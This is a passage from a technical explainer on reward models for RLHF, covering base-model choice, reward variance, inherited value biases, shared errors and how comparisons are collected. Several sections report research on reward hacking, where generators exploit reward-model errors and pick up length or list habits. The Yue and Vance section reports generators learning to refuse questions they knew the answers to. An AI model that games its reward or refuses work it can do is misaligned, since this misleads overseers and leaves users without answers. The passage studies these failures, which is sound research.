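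The choice of comparisons matters too. Two reward models that started from the generator's own checkpoint but trained only on Skywork's comparisons brought the generator to 57.0 and 58.5, about two to three points lower than reward models that also trained on Tulu's. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu collection, so they were unfamiliar to these two reward models, which may explain the gap. But the Tulu collection is also larger and includes answers written by the generator, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

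The drift penalty may also explain the gap. A fixed penalty has more effect when a reward model's scores are close together than when they are widely spread. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the poorly performing reward models with the penalty weight cut from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because the spread of scores can differ between two reward models by a much larger factor.

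### Why the best selector can be a poor trainer

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it picks an answer that scores 0.9 whether the next best scores 0.89 or 0.1. Choosing the best of 16 samples can make an output at most 16 times as probable as it was. Training has no such limit, so it can shift the generator toward outputs where the reward model's errors are large. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because PPO and similar algorithms change an output's probability according to how far its score is above or below the expected score.

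Razin and colleagues measure these gaps with the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, a generator $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the generator's outputs, and $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs sampled independently. In words, the variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs. Outputs count in proportion to how often the generator produces them, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one generator and a low variance for another.

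Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, which people rank A, B, C, D from best to worst. Two reward models, P and Q, score the answers from 0 to 1, and two generators produce them with different probabilities.

| Answer | Score from P | Score from Q | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% | 50% |
| B | 0.98 | 0.00 | 30% | 0% |
| C | 0.96 | 0.20 | 50% | 0% |
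| D | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% | 50% |

P ranks all six pairs correctly and Q ranks only three correctly, so P is better for picking outputs. However, P is nearly useless for training generator 1. Its average score for generator 1's answers is 0.974, so answer A exceeds the average by only 0.026. Under Q the average is 0.3 and A exceeds it by 0.7, which makes the push towards A about 27 times as strong. The reward variance is 0.00024 under P and 0.13 under Q. P is better for training generator 2, which produces A and D equally often. P separates these two answers completely, with a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0625 under Q.

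Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the objective is almost flat. Small changes to the generator's weights hardly alter the average score, so the algorithm has little guidance on how to change them. Multiplying every score by 100 would increase the variance but would also amplify the noise from estimating the update from a few samples. In preliminary tests, such rescaling did not change the results.

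They also proved that different generators can need different reward models, as in the example, but the proof uses a simplified generator with one adjustable number for every possible output.

Their experiments suggest that copying the generator's weights does not by itself produce high reward variance. They trained five reward models, all starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint of the generator, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A high-quality reward model labelled the comparisons in place of human judges. The five models differed only in how many of their training comparisons used the generator's own outputs. Reward variance was 0.31 when none of the comparisons did and 0.63 when all of them did. Across the same range, accuracy on the generator's outputs rose from 59% to 66%, while accuracy on other models' outputs fell from 76% to 63%.

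Razin and colleagues also compressed the judge's own scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The resulting reward model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and the generator improved more slowly with it than with the imperfect ones. Across these six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy correlated at −0.40, but this may not hold generally, because one of the six was built to be accurate but unhelpful. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off earlier and could turn into losses.

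A further experiment used four public reward models to train several generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model varied by generator. One reward model had the highest variance for every generator but was also inaccurate. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward.

Low variance in their scores could explain why the Llama-based reward models failed to train Tulu. They ranked Tulu's answers well in best-of-16 sampling, but a model can rank answers correctly even when their scores barely differ. Malik and colleagues cite the theory but don't report variances for their 17 reward models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

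### The case for a stronger base model

A developer who will only start from the generator's own checkpoint may lose accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small sets of human judgements. They compared the results on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark described above. At the end of 2024, half of the top 30 entries on its public leaderboard had started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the best base model of similar size scored 3% to 14% higher than the Llama model, and that models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families consistently beat it.

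They did not train a generator with any of these reward models, so a 14% gain in benchmark score is weak evidence of how much training would improve. The three Llama-based reward models that did poorly with Tulu had the highest RewardBench scores of the 17, between 88.6 and 89.3.

The same study supports starting after supervised fine-tuning rather than from the pretrained model. A reward model built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, and one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 84.2. Starting from Tulu's later stages gave lower scores than starting from SFT, with 81.6 after preference optimisation and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. On the newer benchmark, Malik and colleagues also found that the pretrained model was the worst starting point, but they saw almost no difference between Tulu's stages.

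### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained reward models on 82,000 comparisons, starting from the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. The largest reward model gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult user requests. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest. Results on coding tests differed by less than 1%.

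With the smallest reward model, the generator learned to write longer answers and scored much higher on ArenaHard without the style adjustment than with it. Answer lengths stayed far more stable with the largest reward model. Training with the smallest also collapsed after about 350 steps. Wang and colleagues extended it to 950 steps by bounding the scores and changing how they averaged the loss. In a separate run with the 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter generator, neither these measures nor the drift penalty was needed.

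This experiment shows the benefit of a larger reward model, but none of the four reward models was a copy of the generator, so it can't show whether a 7-billion-parameter copy would have done better than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

NVIDIA's finished generators are further evidence that a reward model can train a generator it was not copied from. They started from the pretrained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while the reward model was built from the older Qwen2.5. Training with it raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 90.1, but its score on a test of strict instruction following fell from 70.8 to 50.1. The team also built reward models from Qwen3, which is closer to the generators. At 14 billion parameters, the Qwen3 reward model scored 91.7 on RewardBench in its better mode, and the Qwen2.5 one scored 93.2. This comparison, too,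 covered only benchmark scores, not the results of training generators with each reward model.

Wang and colleagues drew their training prompts from the reward model's comparison data because training often became unstable with prompts unlike those in that data. This instability is consistent with the weaker results of the Skywork-only reward models in the Tulu experiment.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, compared reward models across families in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. As a baseline for their own method, they used PPO to train four generators with each of five existing reward models and averaged the results over 20 tests. Their table names the base model of each reward model.

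| Generator | Before training | InternLM2, 7B | InternLM2, 20B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 2, 27B | Qwen2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 |

For every generator, whatever its family, the 72-billion-parameter reward model was the best of the five and the 27-billion-parameter one came second. Size may explain this, but so may the training data, which differed between the reward models. A shared family may also have had some effect. The smaller InternLM2 reward model did about as well as the Llama-based one when it trained an InternLM3 generator, but was 1.2 to 2.1 points behind with the other three. However, the Llama-based reward model had no comparable advantage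 with the Llama generator. If a shared family helped in these runs, the benefit was small and inconsistent.

### Extra training before the comparisons

Developers can also improve a copied model before training it on comparisons from their own labellers. Anthropic's researchers did this with public judgements and called the stage preference model pretraining. WorldPM, a 2025 version of Qwen2.5-72B, extended this stage to about 15 million preference examples. When Wang and colleagues used WorldPM as a starting point for their reward model, it was ahead early in training, but the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2 against 94.1. The extra stage may add little to a large model when developers have enough good comparisons.

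POLAR, the method Dou and colleagues proposed, needs no human judgements in the extra stage. They collected outputs from many language models and trained the reward model to recognise which outputs came from the same one. Each example contains a prompt, two outputs from one model and a third from another. The reward model compares one output with a reference, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to score a pair from the same model above a pair from different models. The aim is for the reward model to learn the many ways in which outputs can differ before it learns which differences people care about.

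Annotators then rank three outputs. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. When the reward model is later used to train a generator, it scores each new output by its similarity to a good reference answer. Ordinary reward models don't have a reference answer, so POLAR's large lead over them is not a fair measure of how much the extra stage helps.

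Dou and colleagues therefore removed the two components in turn. The generator, InternLM3 8B, averaged 56.5 before training and 63.2 after training with the full 7-billion-parameter POLAR model. Removing the extra stage lowered the result to 60.8, and also removing the reference answers lowered it to 59.7. With a 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR, the three results were 62.6, 59.5 and 57.6. The extra stage added 2.4 points with the larger reward model and about 3 with the smaller one. POLAR started from InternLM2.5 models and improved all four generators in the table above, including those from the Llama and Qwen families. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 47.4 to 56.3.

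### Giving the reward model the generator's current state

A reward model copied from the generator starts with the same weights, but training then changes both networks. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, proposed sending information from the current generator to the reward model throughout training. In their system, R2M, a small attention module selects useful information from the hidden states that the generator computes for each answer and combines it with the reward model's own final hidden state. The combined state then goes to the scoring head.

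At first the reward model uses only its own hidden state. The weight on that state then falls along a cosine curve as the generator's contribution grows, reaching one half midway through training unless the developer sets a higher minimum. Training continues only for the attention module and the scoring head, so the updates need little computation. The module can also connect networks with hidden states of different sizes, so the reward model can use the generator's current state without sharing its weights.

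Huang and colleagues report that adding R2M to a standard algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, by 5.2% to 8.0%. Adjusted for length, the gain was 2.9% to 6.1%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gain was 6.3%.

The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, the system treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. This may help the reward model keep up with changes in the generator's hidden states, but it can't reveal that the reward model ranked the two answers in the wrong order. If the generator has found a way to earn undeserved high scores, the update will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

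### Choosing between lineage and size

For best-of-N sampling, a practitioner can choose the most accurate reward model and ignore its lineage. For reinforcement learning, the choice depends on the developer's resources. If the reward model has to be about the same size as the generator, starting from the generator's checkpoint or another stage of the same training is sensible, because it requires no extra resources and did several points better in the Tulu experiment. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top model to their own checkpoint rather than download that model.

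If a much larger model is available, the NVIDIA and Shanghai results are good reasons to use it even though it isn't a copy of the generator. No experiment here compares a large, more distantly related reward model with a small copy of the generator trained on the same comparisons, so how much extra size makes up for a more distant starting point has not been measured. Some developers can avoid the choice by fine-tuning a larger model from the same family as they did the generator, then building the reward model from it. Malik and colleagues built such reward models from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, and the better of them scored 72.2 on their benchmark, against 68.2 for the best one built from the 8-billion-parameter SFT model. They did not use the larger reward models to train the smaller generator.

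A developer can compare several candidate reward models with a small test before committing to a full training run. The developer samples a few answers per prompt from the generator, puts the candidates' scores on a common scale, and measures how widely each candidate separates the answers and how often it agrees with people about which is better. A short training run with the most promising candidates would then show whether the generator improves on tests that don't depend on the reward model.

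## What does a reward model inherit from its starting weights?

The starting checkpoint affects both which answers a reward model favours and how well it trains a generator. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models. Those built from Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words such as "freedom" and "success", while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appears in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any training on human preferences.

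### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The study builds on exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study, several of the same researchers tried this on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

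To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into agency words, which concern the pursuit of individual goals, and communion words, which concern relationships with others. The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each version, they ranked the dictionary's nouns by score and took the median rank of each group.

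For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words such as "freedom" higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The scores therefore reflect something about the meaning of the question, because a reward model that scored "freedom" highly in every context would not show this reversal.

The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium-sized. The two families overlap a good deal. If both groups of results followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would exceed a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based reward models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based ones also had more communion words than agency words, averaging 3.67 and 2.33.

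A second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the question about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher on both questions, which looks more like a bias towards certain words than a moral judgement.

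Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while the six Llama-based ones had 3 to 8 billion. Size or training data could explain part of the difference, so the researchers also examined the base models and trained their own reward models.

### The log-ratio of two models as a reward

Researchers can rank words by a language model's probabilities, just as they can by a reward model's scores. Christian and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. For the best thing, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma. The pattern again reversed for the worst thing. These results held for both the chat and pretrained versions.

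They also compared the two models through an implicit reward, which is a reward calculated from the probabilities of two language models. Under the drift penalty, the best possible generator has the starting probabilities multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi_2$ the result, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

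where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and so does not affect comparisons between answers. The formula can be applied to almost any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log-ratio is a poor guide because it can be largest for tokens that neither model would produce. If Gemma assigns a code fragment a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama assigns it $10^{-9}$, the log-ratio is 6.9. A word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama has a log-ratio of only 1.8. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.63 for the word and almost zero for the code. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted measure recovered all ten.

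Of the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" scored highest on the "greatest thing ever" question and "Love" scored second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model, and the gap generally grew with model size. These results make it unlikely that the difference between the reward models comes only from their sizes.

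### How much preference data removes the difference?

In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each saved version to score every token in the vocabulary.

The first pair of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork's public collection. The gap between the two reward models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, then stayed about the same without closing. Training narrowed the gap by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowering its scores for communion words such as "neighbors". Training moved the Llama-based model the other way, raising its scores for "families" and "marriages".

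The researchers then used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. Skywork's public collection is smaller than this, but Meta collected many times this amount for Llama 2.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough to remove inherited preferences. Reward models built from Qwen2.5 3B, a chat model from Alibaba, favoured communion words even more than Gemma-based ones did, and the gap between them and Llama-based ones remained after 106,000 comparisons. A gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers had kept the unembedding layer and added a term to the loss that preserves the network's ability to write text, which may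 also have preserved the inherited preferences.

The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the copied weights and trains small matrices added to them. Reward training more often changes all the weights, which might remove the difference with less data.

### From one word to a long answer

A researcher can score every single-token answer and be certain which scores highest. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token answers, so longer answers require a search that can miss the best ones. In their earlier study, the researchers searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found patterns similar to those for single tokens.

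A slight preference for agency words will probably matter little in a typical chatbot answer, such as instructions for repairing a bicycle, because the answer runs to hundreds of tokens and its score also depends on accuracy, relevance and style. One-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever are unlike most of the text in preference data, so the reward model learns little from that data about how to score them. Inherited preferences may therefore be stronger there than in ordinary answers.

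Small but consistent preferences can still matter in training. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the Tulu experiment, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival by $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4. Advice on whether to take a job far from one's family might shift noticeably, because a good answer could stress either independence or closeness. Christian and colleagues did not train generators with these reward models, so the size of any shift is unknown.

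### Why a scoring head generalises better to new wording

The log-ratio can also serve as a trainable reward model. The developer copies a language model, keeps its unembedding layer and uses

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training then makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. This is direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, and it produces a generator without a separate reward model.

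Several studies found that an implicit reward model of this kind ranks unfamiliar answers less accurately than an explicit one, which has a scoring head, even when both start from the same weights and train on the same comparisons. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how each score depends on the exact words of an answer.

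In this example, the right answer to a question is yes, and "Yes" beat "No" in a single comparison. The table shows how the implicit reward (with $\beta = 1$) changes if training triples the weight on "Yes", divides the weight on "No" by three and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 78.3% | 0.67 |
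| No | 40% | 8.7% | −1.53 |
| Sure | 10% | 6.5% | −0.43 |
| Nope | 10% | 6.5% | −0.43 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes" but loses probability, because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 100%. It ends up with exactly the same reward as "Nope", so the comparison has not trained the implicit reward model to score the right one higher.

A scoring head does not divide a fixed total among tokens. If training changes only the head, one step on a comparison changes the score of a new answer by

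$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\text{new}},\, h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome, and each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of an answer. The angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Pretraining tends to give answers with similar meanings similar hidden states, so the state after "Sure" should resemble the state after "Yes", and its score rises too. The explicit reward model can use what the base model learned about meaning even when a new answer shares no words with the old ones.

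Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for one-token answers and fixed hidden states. An implicit reward model stays at chance when ranking tokens absent from its training answers, while an explicit one can rank them correctly if the hidden states are suitably arranged. With longer answers, the implicit one can do worse than chance. In one experiment, they trained both kinds to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four wordings of each. The explicit reward models were perfect on both those wordings and paraphrases of them. The implicit ones were also perfect on the original wordings, but were right only about 2% of the time on the paraphrases.

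They then trained both kinds from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on general chat comparisons and then on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
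| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reward models with a scoring head did better than implicit reward models, which score answers by a log-ratio, when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, the implicit ones did ten points better, and the theory does not explain why. Implicit reward models are therefore weaker mainly at handling new wording. Scoring heads also separated answers more widely, which should help reinforcement learning.

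Razin and colleagues found evidence against another explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them, before it can recognise them. They used a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, but never produced a correct route.

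### Inherited skill

Reward models inherit abilities as well as preferences from their starting weights. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several chat models on the same mixtures of comparisons and reported their scores by subject. With the Tulu and Skywork comparisons combined, the best reward model built from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 in mathematics, and the best one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7. The Qwen-based one also beat reward models built from two 70-billion-parameter Llama descendants, which scored 69.9 and 67.8. Qwen's chat models are strong at mathematics. Among reward models built from the pretrained versions, the Qwen-based one also scored higher, by 68.3 to 61.2, so at least some of the advantage came from pretraining.

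The same Qwen-based reward model scored 79.8 on safety, against 89.6 for the Llama-based one, so a base model that is better in one subject can be worse in another. The mathematics test has only 183 prompts, which makes differences of a few points unreliable. Qwen's lead in mathematics also depends on the training data, and was 0.6 points with the Tulu comparisons alone. Two newer reward models from Skywork, built from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored 77.6 and 77.0 respectively, so a good training recipe can apparently make up for a weaker base model.

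### Do copies share blind spots?

The main objection to building a reward model from the generator is that it can also inherit the generator's mistakes. If the generator's weights encode the wrong opening date for a bridge, a reward model that starts from those weights may encode the same wrong date and give it a high score, so training never corrects the mistake. A reward model built from unrelated weights might encode the right date, or at least a different wrong one.

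Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with the same pretraining share errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch. The versions differed only in their random starting weights and in which samples they saw from the same text collection. The researchers then trained five reward models from each version, for 25 per size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons.

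When one reward model picked the best of many outputs and others scored its choice, those from the same pretrained version as the first gave it higher scores than those from other versions did. They shared some of the first model's errors, so they also overrated outputs that it had overrated. Two reward models from different versions disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time. Shared errors also matter for Anthropic's method of training a generator with one reward model and checking the results with another. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models came from models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated reward hacking.

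If reward models with different pretraining make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of those errors. The researchers built some ensembles of five reward models from one pretrained version and others from five different versions. They used each ensemble to pick the best of many summaries and had a larger reward model compare the picks with ordinary outputs. Picks by the ensemble with different pretraining won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Different pretraining also gave better results in reinforcement learning for summaries and chat, but made little difference when the goal was factual consistency.

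However, all five members shared some errors. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter, and they left out numbers. Averaging did not prevent this, because every member scored these habits highly. Some of these habits exaggerate slight tendencies in the labellers' choices, which every member learned from the same comparisons. The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

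The five versions of T5 had the same architecture and drew on the same text collection, so models from different companies might differ more. The study shows that reward models with the same pretraining share errors. It gives only indirect evidence that a reward model shares errors with a generator it was copied from, because the generators in these experiments were not copies of the reward models.

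### Favouring the family's own outputs

Malik and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models favour answers from their own base model. They had eight chat models answer 977 prompts, then ranked the answers using reward models built from Tulu, Llama and Qwen. The reward models built from each base ranked that base model's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. The difference was statistically significant and remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

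Most newer research on this question concerns language models prompted to act as judges, which have no scoring head. A judge may give its own answers high scores because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes subtracting a trusted estimate of each answer's quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) instead compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were responding mostly to the text.

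Evidence for a preference for other models in the same family is more mixed:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families after adjusting for quality. Llama 3 8B, however, gave its own answers lower scores than their quality warranted.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. Among Qwen-based models, nine of 12 pairings of a judge with another model showed a positive bias.
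- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges chose each family's feedback. Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge was 2.8% harsher on its own family than the other judges were.

One proposed cause is familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking the bias to text that the judge itself would consider probable.

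This kind of preference distorts comparisons between generators more than it distorts training. In reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt usually come from one generator, so an equal bonus for each cancels out. A larger bonus for the generator's most typical answers would do harm, because training would then favour the habits the generator already has.

### Errors in an unrelated scorer

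An unrelated reward model has errors of its own, and the generator can learn or exploit them. Yue and Vance (2026) showed this with prompted judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance also tested strict settings. In one, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained generator's answers.

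At that setting, a Qwen judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The judge had the relevant knowledge, but the setting required more than a 98% chance of being correct. For example, it gave Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic a 96% chance. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had previously answered correctly, though none of those capitals had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked that reply, Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

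Judges from three other developers had a similar effect, with Llama refusing to answer for between 89% and 98% of these capitals depending on the judge. A majority vote of five judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Using a scorer from another company therefore does not guarantee different errors.

Yue and Vance also tried a grader with exactly the generator's knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the generator. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of generator and dataset, the average result was almost the same as when training with the correct answers, and the generators refused to answer only 9% to 11% of the questions about former capitals they had known.

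The method failed where the objection to shared weights predicts it would. On one dataset, Qwen was so overconfident that its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed. The vote rewarded many of these mistakes, and training with it did 3.4 points worse than training with the correct answers. Raising the threshold from 20 to 27 closed the gap, but choosing the right threshold requires some questions with known answers. A judge that could see the correct answer beat the generator's own vote by 3.1 points on average and caused no loss of the former capitals.

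## How are pairs and rankings of outputs collected?

A reward model gets its knowledge of language and some preferences from its starting weights, but it learns what labellers prefer from comparisons. These are expensive to collect, and Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the price of a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Developers rarely publish the details of how they collect comparisons, but NVIDIA has released both its data and its procedure, so its work makes a good example.

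### One comparison from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons. Suppose the team samples a prompt from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, in which a user asks how to remove a screw with a stripped head. Two models from a pool of 17 answer it. Three to five annotators then read both answers independently. Each gives a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, and explains the choice in a sentence or two. Annotators may search the web but may not ask a language model.

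If four annotators give 2, 2, 1 and −1, the team keeps the three numbers that agree best, 2, 2 and 1, and rounds their average to 2. The training record contains the prompt, the second answer as preferred, the first as rejected, and a strength of 2. The team discards a comparison if any annotator marks neither answer as valid, or if the three closest numbers are more than two points apart. It also leaves a comparison out of reward training if the average rounds to zero.

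Annotators can compare two answers even when both are bad. If both would damage the screw further, they can prefer the one that does less damage, and the reward model can learn from the difference.

### Where prompts come from

A developer without a suitable product has to pay people to write prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did this for the first InstructGPT models because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Their labellers wrote tasks of their own choosing, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses people described when applying for access. For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts, starting with simple requests and moving to harder ones.

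Once OpenAI had an early InstructGPT model on its website, customers became the main source of prompts. A recurring notice told them that their data could be used for training. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from each customer, and filtered personal information out of the training set. It also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a reward model might have scored well on the test partly because it had trained on near-copies of the same customer's requests.

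Product traffic shows what people ask for, but it is repetitive and unbalanced. To reduce the traffic from Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues first removed conversations that failed privacy and safety checks. They then used a small language model to convert each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and discarded prompts whose embeddings were very close to those of others. Finally, they balanced the remaining samples so that at least 10% were the first turn of a conversation and no character supplied more than 3%. They also adjusted the mix of languages, regions, purposes and conversation lengths to match either the original traffic or a chosen target.

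Balancing prompts by difficulty was harder. Nie and colleagues looked for prompts where several answers received widely spread reward scores, because scores for different prompts are not on a common scale. A common method, which looks for prompts where the generator's answers get low scores, selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts because long conversations received lower scores regardless of quality.

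Labellers who judge answers to other people's prompts also have to guess what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and they acknowledge that a labeller's reading may differ from the user's intention. Someone who wrote the prompt knows the intention but may favour an answer that agrees with them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as an open question, and notes that live conversations are impractical if the person chatting can't also judge the answers.

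### Choosing outputs to compare

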